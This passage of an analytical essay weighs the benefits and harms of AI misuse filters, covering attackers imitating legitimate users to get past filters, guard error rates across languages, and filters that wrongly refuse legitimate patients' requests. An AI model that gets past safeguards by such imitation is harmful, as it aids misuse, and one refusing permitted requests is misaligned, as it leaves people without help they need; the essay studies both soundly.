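An attacker who copies a legitimate user perfectly receives the same mix of answers, so any mix worth q to the user is worth at least Γ(q) to the attacker. The developer can achieve this minimum by ignoring the conversation and always using the safest mix worth q to the user. Questioning users doesn't lower the minimum if attackers can copy the replies. The developer can lower it by writing better answers, such as an explanation that helps a tester fix the flaw but tells an intruder less.

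The consequence for a mechanism that can only answer or refuse is stark. If it refuses a share r of requests that all look alike, it refuses the same share of attackers and legitimate users, and its net benefit per request is:

r[πs₀uA − (1 − π)(h − g)B]

Here π is the share of those requests that are attacks. The bracket doesn't depend on r, so if refusing some of the requests reduces harm, refusing all of them reduces it most. If the bracket is negative, the mechanism should refuse none. A cleverer rule for choosing which requests to refuse wouldn't help, because there is nothing to base the choice on.

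This result describes the worst case, and real attackers often imitate legitimate users less well. Many ask openly for what they want, as the Iranian actor did in the requests that Claude refused, and a filter that reads only their words can stop them without affecting anyone else. If the difference between the attacker's conversation and a legitimate one is δ, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (always distinguishable), the minimum can fall by at most δ. *Safeguards Based on Copyable Context* gives reasons to expect δ to be small for capable attackers. It cites a study in which attacks designed with knowledge of the defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve defences tested, and a hacking campaign whose operators falsely claimed to work for a legitimate security organisation. The paper measures the help attackers receive rather than the harm they go on to do,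 so a positive minimum doesn't by itself mean that anyone gets hurt.

To do better, a developer needs information that attackers can't copy, such as a verified job or an account with a long history. If β is the most help the developer will tolerate giving attackers, d is how far the credential separates the two groups on the same scale, and η allows for imperfect copying of everything else, then any successful scheme must satisfy:

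β + d + η ≥ Γ(q)

Suppose in the example that β is 0.05 and copying is perfect, so η is 0. Giving testers a value of 0.7 then requires d to be at least 0.2, which means the credential must correctly classify at least 60% of people in a group with equal numbers of testers and intruders. Giving them 0.9 requires about 83%. Meeting these minimums doesn't guarantee success. Credentials are also less useful when people steal or lend them, or when an authorised holder is the attacker.

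The psychiatrist in IatroBench had no credential of this kind, only a professional way of writing, which the patient could have imitated to get the tapering schedule. If the model had checked medical licences, real psychiatrists would still have received the schedule, but the patient with ten days of pills would not have, because they had no licence.

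## Weighing unlike harms in law and medicine

The severity ratio compares harms of different kinds, such as a poisoning that a filter prevents and a seizure that follows a refusal. Testing the filter cannot show how severe one is relative to the other. Courts and drug regulators have made similar comparisons for decades, because airbags, vaccines and medicines also injure some people while protecting others. Courts seldom put a number on the ratio, but most American courts are clear about what to compare a product with, while AI developers often leave this vague.

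### The risk-utility test

American courts judge most claims about dangerous designs by a risk-utility test, which weighs a design's risks against its benefits and against alternative designs. The Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, a summary of American law that the American Law Institute published in 1998, contains an influential wording of the test. It isn't binding, but courts can adopt it. Under section 2(b), which Open Casebook's *Products Liability* reproduces, a design is defective if a "reasonable alternative design" could have reduced or avoided a foreseeable risk, and not using that alternative makes the product "not reasonably safe".

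Twerski and Henderson (2009), in *Manufacturers' Liability for Defective Product Designs*, call this a marginal test because courts use it to judge whether a safer version of the same kind of product would have been worth its cost. Under an aggregate test, courts would judge whether the whole category, such as airbags, does more harm than good. They write that American courts have never imposed liability on that basis, though their later article allows a narrow exception for very dangerous products of little use, such as exploding cigars. Twerski and Henderson drafted the Restatement, so they are defending their own work when they call section 2(b) the strong majority rule, but they support the claim with a review of ten years of court decisions.

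Failure-First proposed a "net safety verification", which is closer to the aggregate question because it compares having a mechanism with not having it. A mechanism can pass that comparison and still be defective under section 2(b).

The filter on the hypothetical health chatbot averts 75 successful attacks per million requests and causes about 5,000 harmful events. Suppose another filter at the same price would avert 74 attacks and cause 2,000 harmful events. If an attack is 100 times as bad as a harmful event, the chatbot's filter reduces net harm by 7,500 − 5,000, or 2,500 units, and the other filter would reduce it by 7,400 − 2,000, or 5,400. The operator could truthfully claim a net reduction in harm, but an injured patient's lawyer could point out that the operator had chosen the worse filter. The operator's choice makes sense only if the one extra attack is worse than 3,000 harmful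 events.

Failure-First's memo discusses alternative designs and lists testing alternatives as a separate service. That service would be the more useful of the two for a claim under section 2(b). An alternative that appears later doesn't automatically count against the original. Anthropic's retrained biology classifier diverted far fewer people than the launch version, but most American courts don't hold sellers responsible for information unavailable at the time of sale. A court would therefore ask whether Anthropic could have built the better version at launch.

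### The laxer test for drugs

Section 6(c) of the Restatement treats prescription drugs and medical devices more leniently. Henderson and Twerski (2015) explain in *Drug Design Liability* that a drug's design is defective only if reasonable health-care providers who knew its risks and benefits would not prescribe it for "any class of patients". A drug that is too dangerous for most patients is therefore not defective in design if such providers would still prescribe it for a small group.

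Courts judge drugs and cars differently because doctors can direct a dangerous drug to the patients who need it and keep it from the rest. Nobody does this for cars, so courts judge a car by its overall effect on everyone likely to drive it. If a car is too dangerous for ordinary drivers, its maker can't defend the design by pointing to experts who handle it well. If most people can drive the car safely, the maker doesn't have to add a costly safeguard that only a small minority needs.

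Failure-First expects courts to judge AI safety mechanisms under section 2(b) rather than 6(c). The reason for the drug rule in 6(c) supports that view, because the rule relies on prescribers, and no prescriber decides which requests a filter should screen. The memo points out that someone configures a robot's safety mechanism once, and may do so for a company with no AI expertise, before the mechanism makes thousands of decisions in a shift. Anthropic's programmes for vetting life scientists and security teams come closer to prescribing, because they let a dangerous capability reach the few people who need it.

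### Who has to prove what

In most states, the injured person must offer plausible proof that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented or reduced the injury. The Supreme Court of California set a different rule in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), which gives the injured person two ways to show that a design is defective. Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if it performs less safely than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the risk-benefit test, the injured person proves only that the design caused the injury, and the manufacturer must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

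The court shifted the burden partly because manufacturers know more about the technical facts. Its list of relevant factors covers:

- the gravity of the danger
- its likelihood
- the feasibility of a safer design
- the cost of that design
- the drawbacks of that design for the product and the consumer

For a filter, gravity corresponds to B in the net benefit formula, and likelihood corresponds to i₁ − i₀. The drawbacks of a looser filter would presumably include the attacks it misses.

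The burden of proof matters a lot when nobody has measured the harm. Suppose a patient has a seizure after a chatbot refuses to explain how to taper a drug, and the developer never studied how refusals affect patients. Under section 2(b), the patient loses unless they show that a better design was available. In California, the developer loses if it can't show that the benefits outweigh the risks. Both rules still require the patient to prove that the missing answer would have prevented the seizure, which is difficult when the log records only a refusal.

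Under section 2(b), the plaintiff has to show an alternative design, as the memo correctly says in one passage. In another, it says the manufacturer must demonstrate a reasonable balance of risk and utility, which is closer to California's rule.

### The airbag cases

Failure-First also misreports *Bresnahan v. Chrysler Corp* (Fukuto, 1995), a case on which it relies. The memo says the California court weighed risk against utility and concluded that an airbag's deployment force was a design defect, but the court did neither.

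Mary Bresnahan drove into the back of another car at low speed. Her airbag inflated and threw her arm against the windshield and its side pillar, fracturing her elbow. She wanted to rely on the consumer expectations test alone, but the trial judge confined her to the risk-benefit test and ended the case after her lawyer's opening statement. The appeal court sent the case back for trial and let her use the test she wanted. It did not decide whether the airbag was defective.

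The ruling is less favourable to developers than the memo's version. Chrysler argued that airbags do enough good in fast collisions to justify injuries like Bresnahan's. The appeal court held that a manufacturer can't use this argument as a defence to the consumer expectations test, although some facts about risks and benefits may be relevant to how safe the product is. A robot's emergency stop could therefore be defective under California law even if its maker proved that it prevents more injuries than it causes.

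It is unclear how widely this applies. Fukuto explains that the state's supreme court held in 1994 that the consumer expectations test applies only where people know from everyday experience how safe a product should be. In *Pruitt v. General Motors Corp* (California Court of Appeal, 1999), another airbag case, the court called the plaintiff's reliance on Bresnahan's case misplaced. But in *McCabe v. American Honda Motor Co* (California Court of Appeal, 2002), the court held that a trial judge had been wrong to rule out the test as a matter of law. Most people have some idea of how a robot should stop, but few could say how often a biology classifier should block a harmless question.

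A test based on consumers' expectations also fits misuse classifiers poorly, because the people these classifiers protect are mostly strangers to the user. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, criticises product liability law for its focus on consumers. He prefers negligence law, which he considers more sensitive to the benefits a risky activity brings to others. He also warns that the threat of liability can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing the risks of their models. Similarly, a developer might avoid studying how many patients its safety filter harms, for fear that a court will see the results.

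### The EU Product Liability Directive

A new European directive reduces the advantage manufacturers gain by not looking for harms. *Liability for defective products* (European Union, 2024) makes them liable for defective products without proof of fault, and it treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) gives the same date as the deadline for member states to write the directive into national law.

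Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that people are entitled to expect, judged by the expectations of the public at large. The directive has no explicit risk-utility test, but courts must consider all the circumstances, including foreseeable use and relevant safety requirements. For a product whose purpose is to prevent damage, such as a smoke alarm, they must also consider any failure to prevent it. A company that sells a misuse filter could therefore face claims about attacks the filter misses as well as harm the filter causes.

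A better product on the market does not by itself make an older one defective, so the directive gives less weight to alternative designs than section 2(b) does. A maker also can't escape liability just by listing every side effect. Failure-First advises manufacturers to document the risks of their mechanisms as drug companies do in package inserts. Such documentation may help in an American court, but in Europe it would not make an unsafe design safe.

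The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but the directive helps in two ways:

- If the claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. This can include new documents that the manufacturer has to compile from its records. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product is defective.
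- If proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, the court presumes a defect or a causal link once the claimant shows that it is likely. The directive gives the need to explain the inner workings of an AI system as an example of such difficulty.

Manufacturers can rebut both presumptions. Someone harmed by a refusal could demand the developer's test results, and a developer that ran no tests would have little evidence to rebut a presumption. The directive thus gives developers a reason to measure harm to legitimate users, although unfavorable results would help the claimant.

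The memo's general point about compliance with regulations is sound, but it supports the point with unsound evidence. It quotes recital 36 of the directive (recitals are numbered paragraphs that explain the articles) as stating that lawful marketing should not free the manufacturer of a defective product from liability. No such sentence appears in the text that went for signature in September 2024, where recital 36 concerns which manufacturers are liable, including those that make components. Recital 36 of the 2022 proposal, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* (2022), covers exemptions from liability. The memo also cites Article 6 for the definition of a defect, which was in Article 6 of the 1985 directive but is now in Article 7.

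The memo's conclusion that EU law offers no safe harbour for harm caused by safety mechanisms is too broad. Article 11 exempts a manufacturer that proves the defect "is due to compliance of the product with legal requirements", although compliance is not a general defence and breaking a relevant safety rule creates a presumption of defect. If a law required robots to stop immediately whenever someone came within a metre, a manufacturer could invoke this exemption when a person fell over a stationary robot. The exemption would probably not apply if the law only required manufacturers to control the risk and the manufacturer chose an abrupt stop itself.

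The directive also covers only death, injury, medically recognised psychological damage, damage to private property, and loss of data not used for professional purposes. It doesn't cover a toxicologist's lost afternoon, or a company's server outage caused by a model refusing to help the server's defenders. It also excludes information as such, and it isn't clear how courts will apply that exclusion to a chatbot's answers. A developer could therefore face no liability under the directive for a filter that does more harm than good.

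### Lawsuits over missing safeguards

American courts are now hearing the opposite complaint, that chatbots had too few safeguards. *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI in February 2026. The plaintiffs claim, among other things, that ChatGPT lacked adequate safety features, reinforced delusions and encouraged suicidal thoughts.

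The main precedent is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which a mother brought after her son's suicide. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida let her design claims go ahead. Moody's *Section 230 immunity for AI chatbot lawsuits 2026* reports that the judge pointed to alleged defects such as the lack of age checks and reporting tools. The National Law Review reports that the court treated the chatbot as a product for these claims, but Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says that question remained open. The case settled before any court decided whether the missing safeguards made the chatbot defective.

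Later developments have not removed the doubt. In April 2026 a federal judge let a suit against OpenAI over a murder-suicide continue, but the dispute was about whether it could run alongside a similar case in state court (Legal Newsline, *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). OpenAI has also asked a court in Florida to dismiss three further suits, arguing in part that ChatGPT isn't a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*).

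If courts treat chatbots as products, the alternative design in such a case is the same chatbot with the missing safeguard added. The developer could reply that the safeguard would have turned away people in crisis who were getting useful help. To argue this convincingly, it would need the same measurements as a developer accused of blocking too much.

### How drug regulators weigh benefit and risk

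Drug regulators usually have controlled trials to work from when they decide whether a product can go on sale, but they rarely reduce the decision to one number. Reviewers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) consider how serious the condition is, what treatments exist, how strong the evidence of benefit is, and what the risks are and how doctors can manage them, then make a judgement and give reasons. The seriousness of the condition matters because a risk of death that is acceptable in a cancer drug would be intolerable in a headache pill. Similarly, a filter that often blocks harmless questions may be acceptable if it guards against nerve agents but not if it guards against rude jokes.

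Drug approval often rests on a comparison with a placebo, so a new drug can be approved without being better than existing ones. No one routinely checks whether newer drugs have made an old one obsolete, either. Henderson and Twerski give the example of Parlodel, which the FDA approved in 1980 to stop women producing milk after childbirth. Reports later linked it to strokes, and its manufacturer, Sandoz, resisted stronger warnings. In 1989 the FDA asked Sandoz to withdraw it for that use because nobody had shown that it worked better than a simpler treatment that included aspirin. The approval still remained in place for some time. Similarly, a filter that reduced harm when its developer installed it can become the worse choice once a better filter exists.

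Drug companies must also keep monitoring their products and report possible dangers. Failure-First recommends the same for AI, with harm from safety mechanisms reported separately from other incidents.

### Severity weights

A list of possible harms is not a weighing of them. Henderson and Twerski cite a study in which the average drug label listed 70 side effects, with no common scale on which to add them up. Severity weights provide one. An analyst assigns each kind of outcome a weight, multiplies it by the number of cases, and adds the results:

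Weighted harm = w₁n₁ + w₂n₂ + w₃n₃ + …

Health economists do something similar when they count a year of life in poor health as a fraction of a year in full health. The urologist's limit of ten biopsies per cancer found also implies a weight.

The table applies invented weights to the health chatbot's filter. It groups the 75 attacks the filter prevented and the 5,000 harmful events it caused according to the worst consequence of each.

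| Worst consequence | Weight | Cases averted | Cases caused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor harm | 0.0001 | 64 | 4,900 |
| Serious illness | 0.02 | 6 | 98 |
| Death | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Weighted total | | 5.13 | 4.45 |

The filter prevents slightly more harm than it causes. The average attack is about 77 times as bad as the average harmful event, just above the break-even ratio of 67. One more death from refusals would raise the harm caused to 5.45 and reverse the result. Raising the weight for serious illness from 0.02 to 0.03 would also reverse it.

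Explicit weights show which harms account for most of the uncertainty in the result, though they don't reduce it. The 4,900 minor harms are nearly all the cases but add only 0.49 to the total, while the two deaths add 2. A developer who wanted to know whether this filter reduces harm would learn more by searching for rare deaths and serious illnesses than by counting refusals more precisely.

The weights are value judgements, and a total with two decimal places can make them look like measurements. Reporting the result for several sets of weights helps, just as a decision curve shows the result at several thresholds.

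### The argument from catastrophe

Some people think that severity weights are irrelevant for the worst kinds of misuse. They argue that an attack with an engineered virus might kill millions, so any reduction in its probability outweighs any number of blocked questions. Anthropic used a milder form of this argument for its Fable 5 classifier, and the arithmetic behind it is sound. If an attack would kill a million people and a classifier lowers its annual probability by 1 in 100,000, the classifier saves ten lives a year on average, which would justify a great deal of time lost to blocked questions.

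One objection is that nobody knows how much a classifier lowers the probability of an attack. An earlier edition of the Restatement used the rabies vaccine as an example of a dangerous product that was fully justified. The vaccine could cause serious injury, but the disease always killed, so a doctor knew what would happen without the vaccine. But for an attack that has never happened, both the starting probability and the effect of the classifier are guesses.

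Defenders of the argument can reply that they don't need an exact probability. Dividing the harm that the classifier causes by the harm of an attack gives the smallest reduction in the probability of an attack that would justify the classifier. If refusals do as much harm each year as ten deaths, and an attack would kill a million people, the classifier has to lower the annual probability of an attack by at least 1 in 100,000. Experts may agree that it does so even if their estimates of the reduction differ a hundredfold.

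This reply holds only if the classifier lowers the probability of a catastrophe. A broad classifier might also slow work on vaccines or outbreak detection, which would make a pandemic more likely to get out of control. If that effect is larger than the effect on attackers, assuming a bigger catastrophe strengthens the case against the classifier. There is good reason to expect a benefit for known weapons, because step-by-step help with making a nerve agent is much more useful to an attacker than to most chemists. The case for blocking general questions about viruses is weaker, because vaccine researchers have to ask them.

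The phrase "any number of small harms" is also misleading, because harms that are small on average can include deaths. If a classifier wrongly refuses 100 million requests a year and one refusal in a million leads to a death, its refusals lead to 100 deaths a year. To prevent as many deaths on average, it would have to lower the annual probability of a million-death attack by at least 1 in 10,000. Some defenders would answer that a catastrophe is worse than the same number of separate deaths, since it could also destroy institutions or harm later generations. That is a reason to give a catastrophe more weight, but not to ignore the deaths that result from refusals.

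The most serious objection is that the same reasoning seems to justify any restriction. If every reduction in the probability of an attack is worth the harm from refusals, a developer should block all of biology, then chemistry, and then perhaps everything. The usual reply is that each further restriction must be justified by the additional risk it removes. The invented figures below show how well that reply works. Harm from refusals is measured in deaths or their equivalent, and the last three columns add it to the expected deaths from attacks.

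| Classifier | Annual chance of attack | Harm from refusals | Total if an attack kills 1 million | 10 million | 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 in 100,000 | 0 | 30 | 300 | 3,000 |
| Narrow | 1 in 100,000 | 4 | 14 | 104 | 1,004 |
| Broad | 0.8 in 100,000 | 15 | 23 | 95 | 815 |
| Blocks all biology | 0.7 in 100,000 | 60 | 67 | 130 | 760 |

If an attack would kill a million people, the narrow classifier is best. The broad classifier is still better than none, so a developer who compared only those two options would choose the broad one and cause nine more deaths a year than necessary. If an attack would kill 10 million, the broad classifier is best, and at 100 million it is best to block all biology. The reply therefore works for moderate catastrophes but not for the largest ones.

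A defender could accept this result, since most people already accept extreme restrictions on work with smallpox. But the estimates it depends on are hardly credible. At 100 million deaths, blocking all biology is better than the broad classifier if it lowers the annual probability by a further 0.045 in 100,000, and no test or expert could establish so small a difference. The argument is much stronger for the first step in the table, where the probability falls by two-thirds with little loss. The argument therefore supports having some classifier for known weapons, but gives little guidance on how much of biology to block.

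Anthropic's own conduct fits this reading. It loosened its biology classifier without being certain that the new version was at least as protective as the old one. A company that believed any protection was worth any number of diversions would not have done that.

### Harm to one group and protection of another

Even a large net reduction in harm may be unfair to the people it harms. Airbags are an example. Mudgett estimated that they killed one person, often in a minor low-speed collision, for every thirty they saved. The people saved were mostly in severe crashes, and many of those killed would presumably have survived without an airbag.

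One defence of airbags is that nobody knows in advance which kind of crash they will have. If the risks fall evenly, an airbag is thirty times as likely to save each driver as to kill them, so each driver has a reason to want one. The same argument can justify an AI safety mechanism that affects everyone alike. For example, a filter that blocks a patient's question also protects that patient, like the rest of the public, from poisoners.

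The argument fails when the harm falls repeatedly on the same people. Suppose a filter protects a million people and averts 100 deaths, lowering each person's risk by 1 in 10,000. It also causes 20 deaths, all in a group of 10,000 people whose medical questions it tends to misclassify. The filter saves 80 lives overall, but it raises each group member's risk by 1 in 500, which is 20 times the protection they receive. They would have good reason to reject the filter even though it passes every test based on totals.

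Someone who cares only about total harm would choose the filter over no filter. Someone who thinks each person's complaint deserves an answer would object that the filter lowers the risk to any one person outside the group by at most 1 in 10,000, while raising it much more for people inside the group. Both should want a filter that misreads the group less often, if one is available. Product law is closer to the first view, since courts often refuse to make a product safer for a minority at the expense of most users. Drug law gives more protection to a minority that benefits from a dangerous drug, but only because doctors can keep the drug away from everyone else.

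Compensation is another way to treat the minority fairly. The European Union's directive notes that some member states compensate people injured by medicines even when the medicines aren't defective. Patients then benefit from a useful drug, and the few it harms don't bear the whole loss. A similar scheme for AI safety mechanisms could pay a worker injured by a robot's emergency stop, because the injury and its cause would be plain. It would do little for a patient harmed by a model's refusal, because the patient may never learn that the model could have helped.

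## Why the result can differ between deployment contexts

Two settings count as different contexts here only if something in the net benefit formula differs between them. This can be the attack share, the error rates, the harm from an attack or a refusal, or the alternatives people have. A refusal does little harm to a patient whose doctor is down the corridor but may do a lot to one who lives two hours from a clinic. Those patients are in different contexts even if they use the same chatbot in the same language.

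### A good total that hides a loss

Suppose the operator of the hypothetical health chatbot also offers it to the registered patients of a few clinics. This second context has the same traffic and error rates, but only 1 request in 100,000 is an attack. In the table, a successful attack counts as 200 times as bad as a harmful refusal, and the unit of net benefit is one harmful refusal.

| Context | Attacks averted per million requests | Harmful events caused per million | Net benefit |
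|---|---|---|---|
| Public chatbot | 75 | 5,000 | +10,000 |
| Clinic patients | 7.5 | 5,000 | −3,500 |
| Both (2 million requests) | 82.5 | 10,000 | +6,500 |

The filter reduces total harm but leaves the clinic patients worse off. It does net harm in both contexts if the severity ratio is below 67, and reduces harm in both if the ratio is above 667. Between those values, it reduces harm in one context and does net harm in the other.

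The total also depends on the mix of traffic. If the clinics' traffic grew to three times that of the public chatbot and the filter stayed the same, the clinics' loss would be 10,500 units and the total would be −500.

A claim of net benefit can therefore mean any of the following:

- **On average:** the mechanism reduces total harm over a stated mix of uses.
- **In every tested context:** it reduces harm in each setting where somebody measured it.
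- **In every context of use:** it also reduces harm in the settings that nobody measured.

The filter meets the first standard but not the second. Failure-First's decision rule covers only tested contexts, although the principle behind it requires evidence across the full range of use. A developer could satisfy the rule by testing one context, while a more careful developer who tested twenty and found one reversal would have to act on that reversal.

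A rule that requires a benefit in every context must also limit how finely contexts can be divided. If a single patient who has a seizure after a refusal counts as a context, the filter did harm in that context, and no mechanism with any false refusals could pass. A sensible rule would use groups that a developer can identify before the harm occurs, such as speakers of a language or patients of a clinic.

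### Airbags and children

Airbags saved far more people than they killed, but front passenger airbags killed children. A child in the front seat, especially a baby in a rear-facing seat, may be much closer to the dashboard than an adult would be, and the bag inflates with enough force to kill at that distance. The overall result was good because most front-seat passengers were adults, so it was of little use to parents deciding where to put a child.

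The United States combined several remedies rather than keeping the original airbag for everyone or abolishing it. Safety officials told parents to put children in the back seat. Regulators let manufacturers make airbags less forceful and let some owners install a switch to turn them off. Later rules required airbags that switch off or inflate more gently for small passengers, and tests with child-sized dummies.

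That history is a better precedent for AI safety mechanisms than a simple comparison of lives saved and lost. The important difference between passengers was visible, so engineers could design for it once they knew about it. A classifier often doesn't have such clear evidence about its users.

### Fukui's simulations in 16 languages

*Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (Fukui, 2026) makes the best-known claim that an AI safety mechanism has opposite effects in different contexts. It reports 1,584 simulations in 16 languages. In each, a language model played ten characters who spent 15 turns in a fictional locked facility. The managers made increasingly coercive demands, including sexual disclosure, forced intimacy and the expulsion of a member into freezing weather.

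Fukui varied "alignment" through a prompt, without changing the model's training. Some or all of the characters received about 200 tokens of safety instructions, always in English. The instructions told them to decline harmful requests, resist group pressure and check each reply against a list of principles. Any other characters ran without these instructions on the same model, which already had safety training. The simulations therefore test the effect of extra instructions, and their results may not apply to safety training.

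The main outcome is a "Collective Pathology Index":

Index = z(monologue) + z(sexual content) − z(protective speech)

Here z is the number of standard deviations each quantity is above or below an average. A program counted text in brackets or between asterisks as monologue and used keyword lists to find the other two. Fukui treats monologue as a sign of withdrawal from the group.

The first study had 150 runs with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. In English, the index was much lower when all ten characters had the instructions than when none did (Hedges' g = −1.844, or about 1.8 standard deviations). In Japanese, it was higher (g = +0.771). The Japanese result is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.06 to 1.92 and 15 runs in each group. The first study, which produced the reversal, was exploratory, although the abstract describes all four studies as preregistered.

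The second study also used Llama, with 1,174 runs. Fukui sorted the languages by whether the index rose or fell with the instructions, and eight fell on each side. The paper reports complete separation between the groups (p < 0.001), but sorting by the sign of the change guarantees this. Across all the doses tested, the slope in the "rising" group was close to zero and not statistically significant. Failure-First says that alignment reversed direction in 8 of 16 languages, a stronger claim than this result supports.

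In the paper's table of results by language, the column for the change in the index also doesn't match the averages in the same rows.

| Language | Change as printed | Change calculated from the same row |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | +0.77 | +0.21 |
| Italian | +1.52 | +0.01 |
| Dutch | +1.87 | +0.19 |
| Spanish | −0.39 | −1.04 |
| English | −2.49 | −1.03 |

The calculated changes are consistent with the group averages elsewhere in the paper, so they are probably correct. If so, the instructions had about the same effect in Spanish as in English, and almost none in Italian.

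### What the index says about harm

The paper breaks the average change in the index into its parts, and this matters more than the errors in the table.

| Part of the index | Eight "rising" languages | Eight "falling" languages |
|---|---|---|
| Monologue | +0.50 | −0.06 |
| Sexual content | −0.23 | −0.20 |
| Protective speech | +0.08 | +0.27 |
| Whole index | +0.19 | −0.53 |

In both groups, sexual content fell and protective speech rose, as one would want from safety instructions. In the first group, the index rose only because the characters wrote more bracketed text. The instructions required them to "internally verify" each reply, so some of that text may be the required check, and it is hard to see why that should count as harm.

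The keyword counts also have problems, since a character who refuses sexual contact may use the same words as one who demands it. In the first study, fully instructed Japanese characters refused forced intimacy 74% of the time, twice the English rate of 37%. Fukui argues that the Japanese refusals mostly appealed to group harmony instead of defending the victim. This criticism is reasonable, but about 89% of Japanese protective speech took this form with or without the instructions.

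Fukui's fourth study tested two other models, GPT-4o-mini and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B. In English the index fell for both, but only GPT-4o-mini's fall was statistically significant. In Japanese it fell slightly for both, but not significantly. Fukui therefore describes the Japanese reversal as specific to Llama. Fukui also acknowledges that using English instructions in a Japanese conversation may have caused the reversal, since no study tested the same instructions in Japanese.

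*How Do Language Models Process Ethical Instructions?* (Fukui, 2026), a follow-up, provides little further support. It compares four models using a different index, which adds protective speech and subtracts sexual content. The expected pattern appeared for Llama in Japanese, but that part of the study reused earlier data. None of the other three models showed it. The follow-up also could not have tested the original reversal, because every character received the full safety instructions. No independent group seems to have repeated the reversal.

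Fukui's simulations are therefore weak evidence that safety instructions do harm in Japanese, but better evidence that the same instructions can affect a model's behaviour differently in different languages. That is reason enough to test in more than one language.

### Error rates in other languages

There is stronger evidence that language affects how often a safety mechanism makes mistakes. Demirkiran and Ernstberger tested 19 guards in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026). Guards are models that check each action an AI agent proposes and block it if it looks unsafe. They translated the user's request into up to five languages and kept everything else the same, including the 1,220 proposed actions and their safety labels. They also measured how much each guard's verdicts changed when they altered only the spacing of the request.

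| Guard | Language of request | Change in benign actions blocked | Change in attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 30B | Amharic | +5.0 points | +1.7 points |
| Nemotron Nano 9B | Amharic | −1.4 | −7.4 |
| ShieldAgent 7B | German | −7.6 | −0.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Turkish | +0.5 | −0.4 |

Switching from English to another language didn't always make the errors worse. ShieldAgent blocked fewer benign actions in every other language than it did in English, and error rates barely changed for the guards built on the most capable models. But the effect on a single request could be much larger than the average. For one request, a guard called TS-Guard blocked 12% of the associated actions in English and 92% in Turkish.

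A difference of a few percentage points in refusals can change the result substantially. Suppose the health chatbot's filter refuses an extra 5% of legitimate requests in English and an extra 10% in Amharic. If refusals are equally harmful in both languages, the rise in harmful events doubles from half a percentage point to a full point, and the break-even severity ratio goes from 67 to 133. Reducing the filter's effect on attacks by 7.4 percentage points would raise the ratio only to 74. At this attack share, a filter that blocks too much is a bigger concern than one that misses more attacks, although a test that measured only missed attacks would rank it higher.

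Models' own safety behaviour also varies with language, but usually by less than Fukui's results might suggest. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) compares 14 models' safety scores in English with their scores across four languages, including English. The average drop was 0.03 on a 0-to-1 scale, excluding two models with perfect scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.65 to 0.53, while Llama 3.3 70B, the model in Fukui's reversal, scored 0.64 on both. These scores are for prompts rather than groups of characters, so they don't refute Fukui's result, but they show no sign of a general collapse in safety outside English.

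*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), which used human annotators, also found that safeguards tended to be slightly weaker outside English, with differences between types of harm. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) warns that the usual problems of comparing attack success rates also apply across languages.

### From tested to untested contexts

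Nobody can test every context, so any claim about all of them rests partly on inference. Statisticians call the problem *transportability*, meaning whether an effect measured in one population can be used to calculate the effect in another. The populations need to be alike only in the factors that change the size of the effect, and researchers can adjust for differences in those factors if they measure them.

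Suppose the health chatbot's filter causes 9 extra harmful events per thousand requests from patients and 1 per thousand from doctors. In the tested context, half of the legitimate requests come from each group, which gives the familiar average of 5 per thousand. A new context has 90% patients and 10% doctors. If patients and doctors there respond as they did in the test, the expected figure is:

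0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.2 per thousand

With the same attack share and the same effect on attacks, the break-even severity ratio rises from 67 to about 109. In general, if z is a type of user, P\*(z) is that type's share of the new context, and e(z) is the effect on that type in the test, then:

Effect in the new context = Σ P\*(z) × e(z)

Reweighting works only if the effect on each type is the same in both contexts. It would fail if patients in the new context had no doctor to call, because each refusal would then do more harm. The developer could add access to a doctor as another characteristic, but only if the test had included some patients without it. Similarly, if the filter makes different errors in Swahili, the developer can't estimate its effect on Swahili speakers by reweighting results from English speakers.

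Differences in attack share are the easiest to handle. If the error rates stay the same, a developer can put the new attack share into the formula, as in the clinic example. The developer also needs to know how the mix of skilled and clumsy attackers differs, which is harder to find out.

Knowing why a mechanism works helps to identify which differences matter. A limit on a robot's force should work the same way whatever language people around it speak, but a limit that protects adults may not protect a child. Language is more likely to affect a text filter. In Demirkiran and Ernstberger's tests of nine small guards, the share of verdicts that changed, beyond the effect of altered spacing, rose from 1.5 points in French to 4.4 in Amharic. Verdicts therefore seem to be less stable in rarer languages, but a developer can't infer from this whether a particular guard will miss more attacks or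 block more harmless actions.

Fukui had even less success finding a characteristic that predicts the direction of the effect. Sorting languages by the amount of available training text matched the rising and falling groups in only 10 of 16 cases. A measure of each country's individualism didn't predict the groups either. Until someone finds a characteristic that does, results from these 16 languages give little guidance about other languages.

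### Testing components together

A safety mechanism's effect can also depend on the other safety mechanisms in the system. Neumann and Singh, in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, argue that components can amplify, dampen or cancel each other's effects, so testing each one separately may miss harm from the combination. Their example is a workplace mental health chatbot. An employee writes that they feel overwhelmed, a database adds recent messages about deadlines, and a classifier labels the combined text a crisis, which leads to a formal report about what may have been a moment of stress. The example is hypothetical and the argument is conceptual, but simple arithmetic shows how the problem can arise even when every component works as designed.

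Suppose two filters each avert 60 successful attacks and cause 2,000 harmful events per million requests. They mostly catch the same attacks, so together they avert 65, but they misread different legitimate users, so together they cause about 4,000 harmful events. At a severity ratio of 50:

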